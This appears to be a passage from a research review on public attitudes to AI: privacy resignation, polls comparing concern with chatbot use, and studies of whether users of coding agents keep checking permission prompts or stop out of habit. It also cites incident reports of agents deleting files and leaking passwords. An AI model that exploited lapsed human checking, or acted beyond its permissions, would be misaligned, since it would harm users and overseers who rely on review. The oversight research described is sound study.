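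People who have given up on controlling their data after they share it can still be careful about what they share. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people who used AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Many felt powerless over what the company did with their conversations once it had them, and some doubted that deleting a chat erased it. Yet they used false names, gave alternative email addresses and kept back photographs.

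Resignation is also easy to confuse with indifference. One participant said "I don't really care too much" and thought that their data was probably not very important in the long run. Chiu and Foote classify this participant as resigned, but a defender of the revealed preference view could cite the same remark as evidence that the person was content.

Many users still think they could leave. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues surveyed 422 people, including some who did not use chatbots, for *"AI is from the devil." Behaviors and Concerns Toward Personal Data Sharing*. Half of the chatbot users said they were willing to stop using them for privacy reasons, such as a data leak. They might not actually stop, but a fully resigned person would see no point in leaving after a leak.

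Resignation explains some of users' behaviour with AI agents better than it explains the rest. A user may leave an agent's data settings alone because they doubt that the company will respect them and have no way to check. But if a permission prompt asks to delete a folder and the user says no, the folder is normally still there afterwards, so the user can see that refusing worked. Someone who approves such prompts unread probably doesn't do so because they think refusing has no effect. They may be resigned in another way, if they think the agent is useless without constant approval and that their employer expects them to use it.

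### AI that people cannot decline

Refusing AI is sometimes impossible, or too burdensome for most people. An employee can close a chatbot in their browser but usually cannot remove the AI that their employer uses to assign shifts. A job applicant may not know that software has ranked their application. In the Pew survey, 62% of Americans said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, but those interactions include AI they did not choose, so not all of them should be counted as acceptance.

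Employers, like technology companies, can produce resignation. Bagger (2021), in *An organisational cultivation of digital resignation*, applied the idea to Workplace from Facebook, a social network that companies introduced for their staff. Employees who object to such a product have to complain to their own employer. More is at stake with AI. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster recalls focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI was shifting power from workers to employers.

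People do not seem to have accepted AI supervisors in advance. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 80% of Americans said they would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and set their tasks and schedule, and 15% said they would be willing. If such supervisors spread, many of the 80% will probably work under one anyway because they need the job. A researcher who looked only at their behaviour would count them as having adopted AI.

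Products can tie AI to something people want. According to *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, drivers get autopilot features in exchange for accepting cameras inside the car and sharing their data. A driver who wants the autopilot but not the cameras can avoid the cameras only by giving up the autopilot. Buying the car shows that the driver prefers the package to another car, but very little about whether they want the cameras.

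### What people do when refusing becomes easy

If people put up with tracking because they think refusal is hard or useless, many should refuse once it becomes easy and effective. Apple created a rough test of this in April 2021. Until then, iPhone owners who did not want apps to track them had to find and change a setting. Apple then required each app to ask permission before tracking the user across other companies' apps and websites. Users could refuse with one tap on a button that asked the app not to track them.

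In the first weeks, the analytics company Flurry estimated that about 4% of American users had agreed, while AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, reported around 40%. Much of the difference is because AppsFlyer counted only people who had seen the prompt, while Flurry's early figure covered users across all apps, many of which had not yet asked.

Suppose 100 people use the new system, 30 of them see a prompt, and 12 of those 30 tap "Allow". The same choices give a rate of 40% among people who were asked but 12% among all users. Rates also vary between apps, since people may trust a familiar shop more than an unknown game, and an app can explain its reasons before it shows the prompt. An average therefore depends on which apps a company measures.

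Even on the higher estimate, most people who saw the prompt refused. Many of them had presumably let apps track them for years, so their earlier behaviour was a poor guide to what they would choose when asked. This seriously undermines the claim that years of use prove consent to tracking. The refusals also count against a strong version of cynicism, in which people have accepted surveillance and would rather not think about it.

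Users' refusals of app tracking are weaker evidence for resignation in particular. Some of those who refused may not have known that apps were tracking them, and others may have known but put off changing the setting. Either explanation would lead to the same refusals as resignation. Tapping "no" also took almost no effort, so even people who minded tracking only slightly would have done it. A better test would measure resignation before the prompt appears and then compare how often resigned and other users refuse. If resigned users refused just as often, their resignation would have been about how hard it was to refuse. If they tapped whichever button was closer, they had probably stopped believing that any choice mattered.

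The prompt also let users block only one way of tracking them between apps. The company behind an app could still study what they did inside it, and most users could not check whether an app complied. A person could refuse every request and still be resigned about their data in general.

### From private choices to politics

People who see no hope of controlling their data on their own may still want the law to do it. In the 2022 survey by Turow and colleagues, 79% of Americans said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how digital companies use personal information, and 53% said it was very urgent. Since 74% were resigned, at least 53% were both resigned and in favour of urgent regulation. These people still wanted control, but may have concluded that managing their own settings was the wrong way to get it.

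Demand for regulation of AI has grown alongside its use. In March 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. The rise in demand for regulation is small and may be partly chance, since the poll has a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. But if people lost interest in controlling AI as they got used to it, one would expect demand to fall, and there is no sign that it has.

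The polls show that use of AI and support for rules are both high, but they don't establish that demand has moved from private choices to politics. To show that, a researcher would have to follow the same people and find that they took fewer precautions of their own while becoming keener on regulation. It also takes no effort to tell a pollster that the government should do more.

People who want AI regulated may be thinking of jobs and electricity bills rather than control over their own lives. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 65% opposed an AI data center in their community. Of those opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, voters worry more about AI disrupting the economy than about it escaping human control. A law that compensated workers and lowered electricity bills might satisfy many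 of these people without giving anyone more say over what an AI agent does with their email.

Voting is a harder test than polling, because a voter who chooses a candidate for their position on AI may have to accept the candidate's other policies. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale reported that candidates of both parties in the US elections of November 2026 campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centers. However, the publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, groups in favour of AI safety did well, and strong legislation had become much more likely.

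AI decided few races, but this is weak evidence that voters do not care about it. Someone can want strict rules for AI and still vote mainly on prices or healthcare. Where both candidates promise similar rules, AI gives voters no reason to prefer either. Local ballot measures separate the issues better, since people can vote on a data center without also choosing a senator, and these measures are among the few contests where AI did seem to matter.

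Resignation could spread to politics as well. Draper warns that feeling powerless may discourage people from acting together, as well as from changing their own settings. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it. In its April 2026 survey, 34% named technology and AI companies among the industries with too much influence over US politics. Someone who believes that those companies write the rules may expect as little from a vote as from a privacy setting. But voting takes much less effort than supervising an agent, because people can vote every few years to limit what agents may do without having to read 200 prompts a day.

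## Does concern about AI predict who uses it?

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, but the share who use ChatGPT more than doubled. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the data on concern, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the data on ChatGPT use.

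| Year | More concerned than excited | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

The 2026 figure for use is not quite comparable with the earlier ones. Until 2025, Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it, and in 2026 the question also covered other chatbots. Use had already risen from 18% to 34% before the wording changed, so the new wording can't account for all of the growth.

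AI use kept growing while worry about AI stayed high, although one might expect worry to keep people away. This looks like the privacy paradox on a national scale.

### Why totals cannot settle the question

In 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 49% used a chatbot. Based on these figures alone, the share of adults in both groups could be anywhere from 1% to 49%. If concern and use were unrelated, it would be about 25%.

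The same totals of concerned people and chatbot users could describe very different countries. If only one adult in 100 were a concerned user, 2% of concerned people would use chatbots while all other adults would, so concern would predict almost perfectly who uses them. If 49 were, 94% of concerned people would use chatbots and no other adults would.

Breaking the totals down by age narrows the range a little. Among adults under 30, 55% are more concerned than excited about AI and 66% use chatbots, so at least 21% must be concerned users. Among those aged 30 to 49, the minimum is 12%. Since about a fifth of American adults are under 30 and a third are between 30 and 49, concerned users must make up at least 8% of all adults, though they could still make up nearly half.

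A steady national figure can also hide opposing changes among age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

### Worried people who use AI every day

Pollsters can learn how many AI users are worried only by asking the same people about both use and worry. Gallup ran such a survey with Microsoft, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports the first results, for 37 countries. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026) gives the figures for adults who had heard of AI.

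| Use of AI | Worried, United States | Worried, Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 68% | 54% |
| Less often | 80% | 72% |
| Never | 74% | 69% |
| Everyone who had heard of AI | 74% | 64% |

Two-thirds of the Americans who use AI every day are worried about it. The table suggests that worry is more closely related to how often Americans use AI than to whether they use it. People who had never used AI were exactly as likely to be worried as Americans overall, so users as a whole must have been about as likely to be worried too. But the share who were worried was 12 percentage points lower among daily users than among occasional users. In Canada, people who had never used AI were more likely than average to be worried, so worry does distinguish users from non-users there.

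The samples are small. If about 300 of the 1,000 Americans used AI daily, the six-point gap between them and people who never used it could easily be due to chance. The 12-point gap between daily and occasional users is less likely to be.

Trust predicts AI use much better than worry does. Antipov reports that 45% of daily users in the United States had high trust in the accuracy of AI's answers, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of those who used it less often and 8% of those who had never used it. But people may use AI because they trust it, or trust it because they have used it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) quotes Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, calling the direction of cause "the biggest unanswered question". He also pointed out that the survey measured only trust in accuracy. People who trust a chatbot's answers may still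 not want it to read their email.

Not all the daily users chose to use AI every day. Gallup told Gault that it counted employed people as daily users if they used AI every day for either work or personal reasons, so an employee whose manager requires them to use AI counts the same as an enthusiast.

### Worried countries and worried people

Comparing countries gives the opposite impression. People in seven rich Western countries were the most worried about AI, yet an average of 29% of them used it every day, compared with 17% in the other 30 countries. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

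If wealth raises both AI use and worry about AI, countries that use AI more could worry about it more, even if the heavier users within each country worry less. Rich countries have more office jobs in which AI is useful, and perhaps more people who think they have something to lose from it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, which covers 47 countries, describes worry as the dominant emotion in many advanced economies and optimism as dominant in emerging ones. Singapore is a rich country that does not fit this pattern. According to Begeek, it had the highest daily use in Gallup's survey, at 46%, and 77% of Singaporeans who had heard of AI thought it would help their country.

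A person's country is a weak predictor of what they think of AI. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 2024 surveys from 29 countries and found that differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, while differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest.

People can also be hopeful and worried at once. In the Melbourne survey, 68% were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more people felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. As in the privacy calculus, a worried person may use AI because they expect it to do more good than harm.

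### A British survey of use and worry

The most detailed evidence on individuals comes from Britain. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) set out to explain why women use generative AI less than men. They suspected that worry about AI's effects on society contributed to the gap, along with the differences in skills, confidence and jobs that other researchers had mostly pointed to.

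The researchers used a government survey of 9,172 adults, 4,225 interviewed in 2023 and 4,947 in 2024. The main outcome was whether people used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. They measured worry by counting how many of four risks each person named: harm to mental health, the climate, data privacy and jobs.

The appendix shows how many people used AI weekly in 2024, grouped by the worries they named, including worries outside the index of four. Some of its figures differ slightly from those in the main text.

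| Respondents | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14.7% | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Optimistic about AI | 28.7% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Named climate impact as a risk | 18.7% | 27.8% | 23.1% |
| Named mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% | 22.2% |
| Worried about having no choice over data sharing | 12.8% | 20.7% | 16.6% |
| Named data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| Named job losses | 11.9% | 18.7% | 15.0% |
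| Named loss of human agency | 10.6% | 15.9% | 13.2% |

In these figures, some concerns predict heavier use of AI and others predict lighter use. People who named the climate or mental health as a concern used AI more than average. They may be younger or know more about AI, since both go with heavier use. A person has to know something about data centers, for example, to worry about how much electricity those centers use. In the same survey, 38.5% of people who said they could explain AI in detail used it weekly.

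Loss of human agency, the worry closest to a demand for control, is associated with the lowest AI use. Among people who named it, 13% used AI weekly, compared with about 19% of everyone else. The correlation is about −0.07, even weaker than the link between concern and sharing in the privacy meta-analyses. Worry about having no choice over data sharing was almost unrelated to AI use.

Optimism about AI predicted use far better than which dangers people named. The figures imply that about 8% of people who were not optimistic used AI weekly, compared with 31% of optimists, a correlation of roughly 0.3. Optimism may partly be a result of use, though, because people who have found AI helpful have a reason to be optimistic.

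### Whether worry matters more for women

Stephany and Duszynski conclude that worry about society is more closely linked to AI use among women than among men. For each of the four risks in their index, use among people who named it, relative to their gender as a whole, was lower for women than for men. For example, women who named data privacy used AI less than other women, while men who named it used AI about as much as men in general.

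Among people who named mental health as a concern, 33.4% of men used AI weekly, compared with 13.9% of women. The women's rate was close to the female average of 14.7%, so the gap is wide mainly because men with this concern used AI much more than other men. Women who named climate impact used AI more than women in general. AI use was four to five percentage points lower among both men and women who named loss of human agency, which was not part of the index.

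The researchers also trained a random forest, a type of statistical model, to predict who used AI weekly. They ran it separately for men and women in three age groups. At ages 18 to 35, the index of worry was the second most useful predictor for women and the fifth for men. It ranked first for both sexes between 36 and 50, and first for women and second for men over 50. But a high rank doesn't show that worry puts people off AI, because worry would also rank high if worried people used AI more.

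The predictions were also only modestly accurate, because the data left out most of what decides whether a person uses AI. Given one weekly user and one person who was not, the models would have picked out the user 61 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In a third test, Stephany and Duszynski matched people from 2023 with people from 2024 of the same gender, age, education and occupation, then checked how often the 2024 person used AI more. Among women aged 18 to 35, the 2024 person used AI more in 34% of pairs where she was also more optimistic about AI's effect on society, and in 14% of pairs where she was not. The figures for men were 38% and 22%. Only the difference for women was statistically significant, but the two differences were similar in size (20 percentage points for women and 16 for men), so this is weak evidence that the sexes differ.

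The matched people were different individuals, so the study did not observe anyone becoming more optimistic and then starting to use AI. The researchers say they cannot show cause. They also relied on people's own reports of how often they used AI.

The age of the data may matter most. In 2024, fewer than one in five respondents used AI weekly for personal purposes. Early users of a technology tend to be enthusiasts, and worried people may start later. If so, the link between worry and use would weaken as AI spread, even if nobody became less worried. For example, someone whose concerns kept them from using a chatbot until 2026 would be a worried non-user in 2024 data and a worried user in 2026 data.

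### Why some people stay away

About half of American adults never use chatbots. In *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew asked them about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, and concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason for 54%. Distrust of the answers was a major reason for 45%, not knowing how to use a chatbot for 29%, and fear of other people's judgement for only 3%.

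If people's explanations are right, concern about personal data helps to keep about 28% of all adults from using chatbots. But people are not always good at explaining their own behaviour. At least 14% of non-users named both lack of interest and personal data as major reasons for not using chatbots, and someone who isn't interested in chatbots would probably not start using one even if it became perfectly private.

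Many users have the same worry. In the same Pew survey, 71% of adults expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure. Only 51% of adults are non-users, so even if all of them expected this, at least 20% of adults, or about two in five users, must expect it and use chatbots anyway. The worry may still be enough to put off someone who sees little benefit in AI.

The order of the reasons may also depend on which ones respondents can choose from. A survey published by the University of South Carolina found that lack of trust was the top reason for avoiding ChatGPT. On Pew's list, distrust of the answers came third, behind lack of interest.

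### The young use AI most and expect the most harm

Two-thirds of American adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults are also the most pessimistic about AI. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 48% expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

Young adults' opinion of AI has worsened quickly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Now 20% trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 30% a year earlier.

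The age group with the most exposure to AI has become more worried, which is evidence against the idea that familiarity reduces concern but doesn't rule it out. Young people may have become used to chatbots while growing more anxious about work. McClain and Park found that 73% of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. They might be even more worried if they didn't use AI so regularly.

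The young adults who worry about AI and those who use it may also be largely different people. Pew's figures would allow for every young adult who is not mainly concerned to use chatbots, along with only 38% of those who are. Concern would then strongly predict lower use among young adults, even though the age group as a whole seems to show that it doesn't.

### Worry for society and worry for oneself

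Refusing to use a chatbot protects a person from some dangers but not others. Someone who fears that a company will keep what they type can avoid that risk by not typing anything. But refusing does almost nothing to prevent AI from causing unemployment, and it may endanger the person's own job if colleagues who use AI get more done. An accountant who worries about unemployment could reasonably respond by using AI more.

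Americans distinguish between AI's effect on society and its effect on them personally. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% expected a negative effect on society, while 31% expected one on themselves. Gallup found a similar difference abroad. Chalfant reports that in 25 countries, most people who had heard of AI thought it would improve their daily lives, but in only 18 countries did most think it would be good for their country.

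The British figures don't clearly show the expected pattern, in which personal worries predict use better than worries about society. People who named job losses as a concern used AI slightly less than people who named data privacy, although not using AI does nothing to prevent job losses. Some may refuse to use it on principle, and Stephany and Duszynski favour an explanation of this kind for women's lower use. Alternatively, people who fear job losses may be older, or do work in which a chatbot is little help.

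The phrase "loss of human agency" has the same ambiguity. Some people who chose it may have been thinking of a machine making decisions for them, and others of humanity losing control of its future. A person with the second fear might still be willing to let an agent book their holidays.

### Using AI and giving it power

Most of these surveys count a person as a user whether they ask a chatbot for a recipe or let an agent manage their bank account. As with smart speakers, concern may affect what people use AI for more than whether they use it at all. In Pew's survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 10% for emotional support. A worried person could use a chatbot to search but not for medical advice or emotional support, and a survey that measured only whether people use AI would miss the effect of that worry.

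Attitudes to autonomous machines vary by task. Bautista and colleagues found that 57% of people across the 29 countries were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with a robot operating on them. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable with both.

In *Autonomy Matters*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how people react when an agent needs less of their approval. Each of the 450 American participants supplied three facts for a group chat and three they did not want the others in it to know, such as a bad habit at work. An agent then spoke for them in a simulated meeting with colleagues or a family discussion about a trip. Some participants had to approve every message. Others saw a request for approval only when the system detected something sensitive, and the rest could only watch.

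Participants were less likely to feel in control when the agent had their secrets and sent everything by itself (42%) than when they approved each message and the agent didn't have their secrets (86%). Yet the researchers found no significant difference in how willing people were to use an agent at the three levels of autonomy.

That is weaker evidence of indifference than it sounds. When the agent knew their secrets, people who could only watch were 0.14 points less willing to use it, on a seven-point scale, than people who approved every message. The margin of error runs from a drop of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 0.6, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect. Participants had also agreed to give their secrets to strangers for $2.80, which the most cautious people would probably have refused.

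What the agent revealed mattered more. Among people who approved every message, willingness to use the agent was 1.1 points higher when it had no access to their secrets. Of the 65 people who noticed sensitive details in the agent's messages and could edit them, 58 removed at least one, so concern did lead to action once people saw something to be concerned about. But 37% of all those whose agent knew their secrets did not notice that it had revealed any.

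The experiment measured willingness after a single session of about 15 minutes. It did not test whether people would install such an agent, connect their own accounts to it or pay for it. A participant willing to let an agent chat about a family trip might still refuse to let it buy the tickets.

### A study that could settle it

Pew may already have the data to begin testing whether concern predicts chatbot adoption. It draws its samples from the American Trends Panel, a standing group that it surveys repeatedly. Some of those who told Pew in 2024 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, and that they did not use chatbots, will also have answered the 2026 survey. If they were slower to start using chatbots than less concerned non-users, after allowing for age and education, concern would predict adoption. In February 2026, 67% of non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot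 within a year, and Pew could check in 2027 whether they had.

A direct test of the demand for control would compare people who want more control over AI with people who are content with what they have. It would need a more exact question than the one about concern and excitement. Researchers would ask people what they would let an agent do with their email or money, then record what they actually allowed.

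Researchers could study this at a company that plans to give 2,000 employees an agent and lets a random half have it six months before the others. They would survey everyone beforehand, and the system would record who switches the agent on, which accounts they connect and which permissions they grant. Within the early group, this would show whether people who wanted control used the agent less or only gave it less power. As with the station cameras, a second survey before the other half get the agent would show whether exposure had changed how much control people wanted.

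To find out whether worry keeps people away, researchers would have to change only how worried people are. They could offer half of a group of non-users a credible guarantee that nobody would store what they typed. If many more people in that half than in the other started using the chatbot, concern about personal data was an obstacle, but if hardly any more did, lack of interest was probably the better explanation.

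All of these studies depend on volunteers. The companies that sell agents hold the best records of what users allow, but researchers would need each user's permission to match those records with survey answers. The people who care most about control are probably the least likely to give that permission.

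## Do users of AI agents check less because of trust or habit?

Surveys of who uses AI don't measure how closely people watch their agents. If a developer approves every request, researchers can't tell from the record of clicks whether the agent has earned that trust or the developer has become habituated to the prompts and stopped noticing them. The difference matters because only earned trust gives the developer a reason to expect few dangerous requests.

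### What trust and habituation predict

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are checking requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a person who never looks approves 100%. Someone who approves 97% refuses 30 requests in 1,000 instead of one, but could still miss the dangerous request because all 30 might be harmless.

Other measures say more about why people approve.

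| What researchers could measure | Prediction if people have earned trust | Prediction if people have habituated |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | High or rising | High or rising |
| Effort spent on each request | Falls for tasks the agent has done well, stays higher for risky ones | Falls for all requests that look alike |
| Planted dangers caught | Few among routine tasks, more where the risk is obvious | Few wherever the request looks routine, even if the risk is obvious |
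| Change within a session | Little, if the user already knows the agent | A steady fall, with some recovery after a break |
| Response to a new agent with the same prompts | Checking resumes | Checking stays low |
| Response to the same agent with new-looking prompts | Checking stays low | Checking resumes |

The most direct test would be to change the agent but keep the prompts, or change the prompts but keep the agent, because trust rests on the agent's record while habituation depends on what the user sees. None of the studies below did this, so their evidence is less direct. Tiredness, deadlines and prompts that nobody could understand can also reduce checking.

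Users need a lot of experience with an agent before that experience justifies much trust. After 50 harmless requests in a row, a user can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of requests are dangerous. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless requests in a row, or 15 working days at 200 a day. These figures assume that the user would have noticed any harm and that the agent's future tasks are like its past ones. Users may also have other grounds for trust, such as published tests or a colleague's experience. But if they check much less at the end of a session than at the start, their experience during the session can rarely justify the change.

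### Experienced users approve automatically and interrupt more

The best evidence of how people's behavior changes with experience comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does after one instruction) among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

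Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in the use of auto-approve reflects "a steady accumulation of trust". In its view, new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users have changed how they exercise control rather than given it up.

The interruptions support this to some extent, since a user who has stopped paying attention has little reason to interrupt. But people mostly interrupted for reasons other than danger. Anthropic had its AI model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have stopped one. An interruption also comes too late for an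 action that takes effect at once, such as sending an email.

Some of the rise in interruptions comes from users switching to auto-approve. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but with auto-approve they have to interrupt it. Suppose the share of turns under auto-approve rose from 20% to 40%, and the interruption rate under each setting stayed the same. The switch would explain the whole rise only if users interrupted 21% of turns with auto-approve and 1% without it. A difference that large seems unlikely, so something else probably contributed, such as the harder tasks that Anthropic thinks experienced users take on.

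The rise in auto-approve is also weaker evidence of growing trust than it looks. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so some users may have needed time to find the setting they wanted. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication on February 18 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start, so part of the rise may reflect differences between users rather than changes in their behaviour.

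Data on Anthropic's own staff fit earned trust better than habit. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can do damage while completing a task.

### Settings that stop the prompts

Many users have stopped some permission prompts from appearing, which goes further than approving them quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic puts the share who allow every command at 5%, and says that another 43% have rules nearly as broad in practice.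 It also reports that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Habituation does not explain these rules well, because it makes people overlook prompts, and someone who writes a rule to get rid of prompts has noticed them and found them a nuisance. They may trust the agent, or they may have decided that reading the prompts isn't worth the effort. They may also have misjudged how much a broad rule allows. Clicking "don't ask again" is harder to interpret, because it takes no more thought than clicking "Allow".

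People approve 97% of the permission prompts they see in Claude Code. That figure excludes actions that a user has already allowed by rule and users who have switched off all prompts. The approval rate is this high even though the remaining users may be more careful and the remaining requests less routine.

### Reviewers of code written by agents

Many developers also check an agent's finished work by reviewing its pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. These reviewers made 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

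Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's review history to 36.8% in the second half, and 52% of reviewers approved more often while 28% approved less often. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and became shorter.

Reviewers became more lenient with agents' code but not with people's. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human programmers' code in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' work.

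Yu and colleagues argue, unconvincingly, that habituation explains these results better than trust alone. Their evidence is that the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. They think reviewers who had merely come to trust agents would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before. But people with good reason to trust an agent should inspect its work less closely, since that is what makes trust useful. Reviewers also write many of their comments to point out problems, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if they read every line.

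The study acknowledges that it did not measure code quality, and all four agents it compared received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved. Pull requests had not become smaller, so the later ones were probably not much easier to review. The study also tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the date, since better agents should get more approvals from new and experienced reviewers alike. Approvals rose with experience for 65% of reviewers but with the date for only 46%. This is some evidence that better code is not the whole explanation, but each reviewer's experience grows as the months pass, so the two effects are hard to separate, especially for someone with only ten reviews.

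Reviewers became more approving of pull requests from agents but not of those from people. This fits a changed opinion of agents, whether or not the agents deserved it, better than it fits habituation. Both appear on the same kind of page, so a habit of approving one should probably spread to the other. This conclusion is uncertain, because the comparison uses monthly averages and does not follow the same reviewers.

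Workload may have mattered too. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had longer queues, because if they had spent the extra time inspecting the code, they would probably have said more about it. A reviewer with a long queue may approve a doubtful change just to shorten the queue, without trusting the agent or being used to its work.

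Nor were these reviewers waving everything through. In the last tenth of their reviews, 58% still ended without an approval.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

In the study that accompanied its August 2026 change of Claude Code's default, Anthropic tested whether people would catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

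Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Habituation would produce this kind of decline, and 50 harmless prompts are too few to justify it as earned trust. If the early and late testers were about 50 prompts apart, their odds of refusing fell by about 2.7% per prompt, the same rate as among the app-store students who saw an unchanging message. The close match may be luck, since Anthropic gives only rounded figures.

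However, the two groups started with very different refusal rates. The students, who knew which permissions to reject, at first turned down 87% of risky apps. Anthropic's testers did not know the study was about how they responded to dangerous commands, and even early on they refused only 17% of them.

Repetition within a session therefore accounts for little of the failure. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those early in a session, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, and about 874 would still have approved it. Some may have become habituated before the session, since habituation can carry over from one day to the next and professional testers may see such prompts often. Others may never have learned to check, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two groups.

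Some testers may also have read the command and approved it anyway, since they had no files of their own to lose and a dangerous command does little harm in a disposable environment. The researchers did not record what testers noticed before approving a command. Being evaluated could have made testers more careful than usual, or made them hurry to finish the coding tasks, which they may have thought were the test.

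Another possible explanation for the decline over the session is that the testers who had already answered 50 prompts when the command appeared were the fastest clickers from the beginning. Anthropic did not report how many testers were in each group or whether it had placed the command at random.

Sometimes a prompt leaves out information the user needs, so careful reading alone would not prevent a mistake. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of problems with agents' access to files, such as deleted work and leaked passwords. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do, with a few reports in both groups. Unclear prompts are a less likely explanation for Anthropic's result, because its automatic check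 blocked 89% of the commands Anthropic showed to testers, so software, at least, could recognise most of them as dangerous.

People can do much better on a different task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry judge 18 plainly worded agent actions, seven of which were unrequested. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions.

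Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published the study in an announcement where it defended replacing manual approval with its own automatic check. The company chose the tasks, the command and the comparison. It has also changed how it interprets users' behaviour. In February, it argued that experienced users who approve automatically are not necessarily giving up oversight, and in August that many users who approve manually are "clicking through reflexively". Both claims could be true, because they concern different groups, but both support letting the agent act with fewer prompts.

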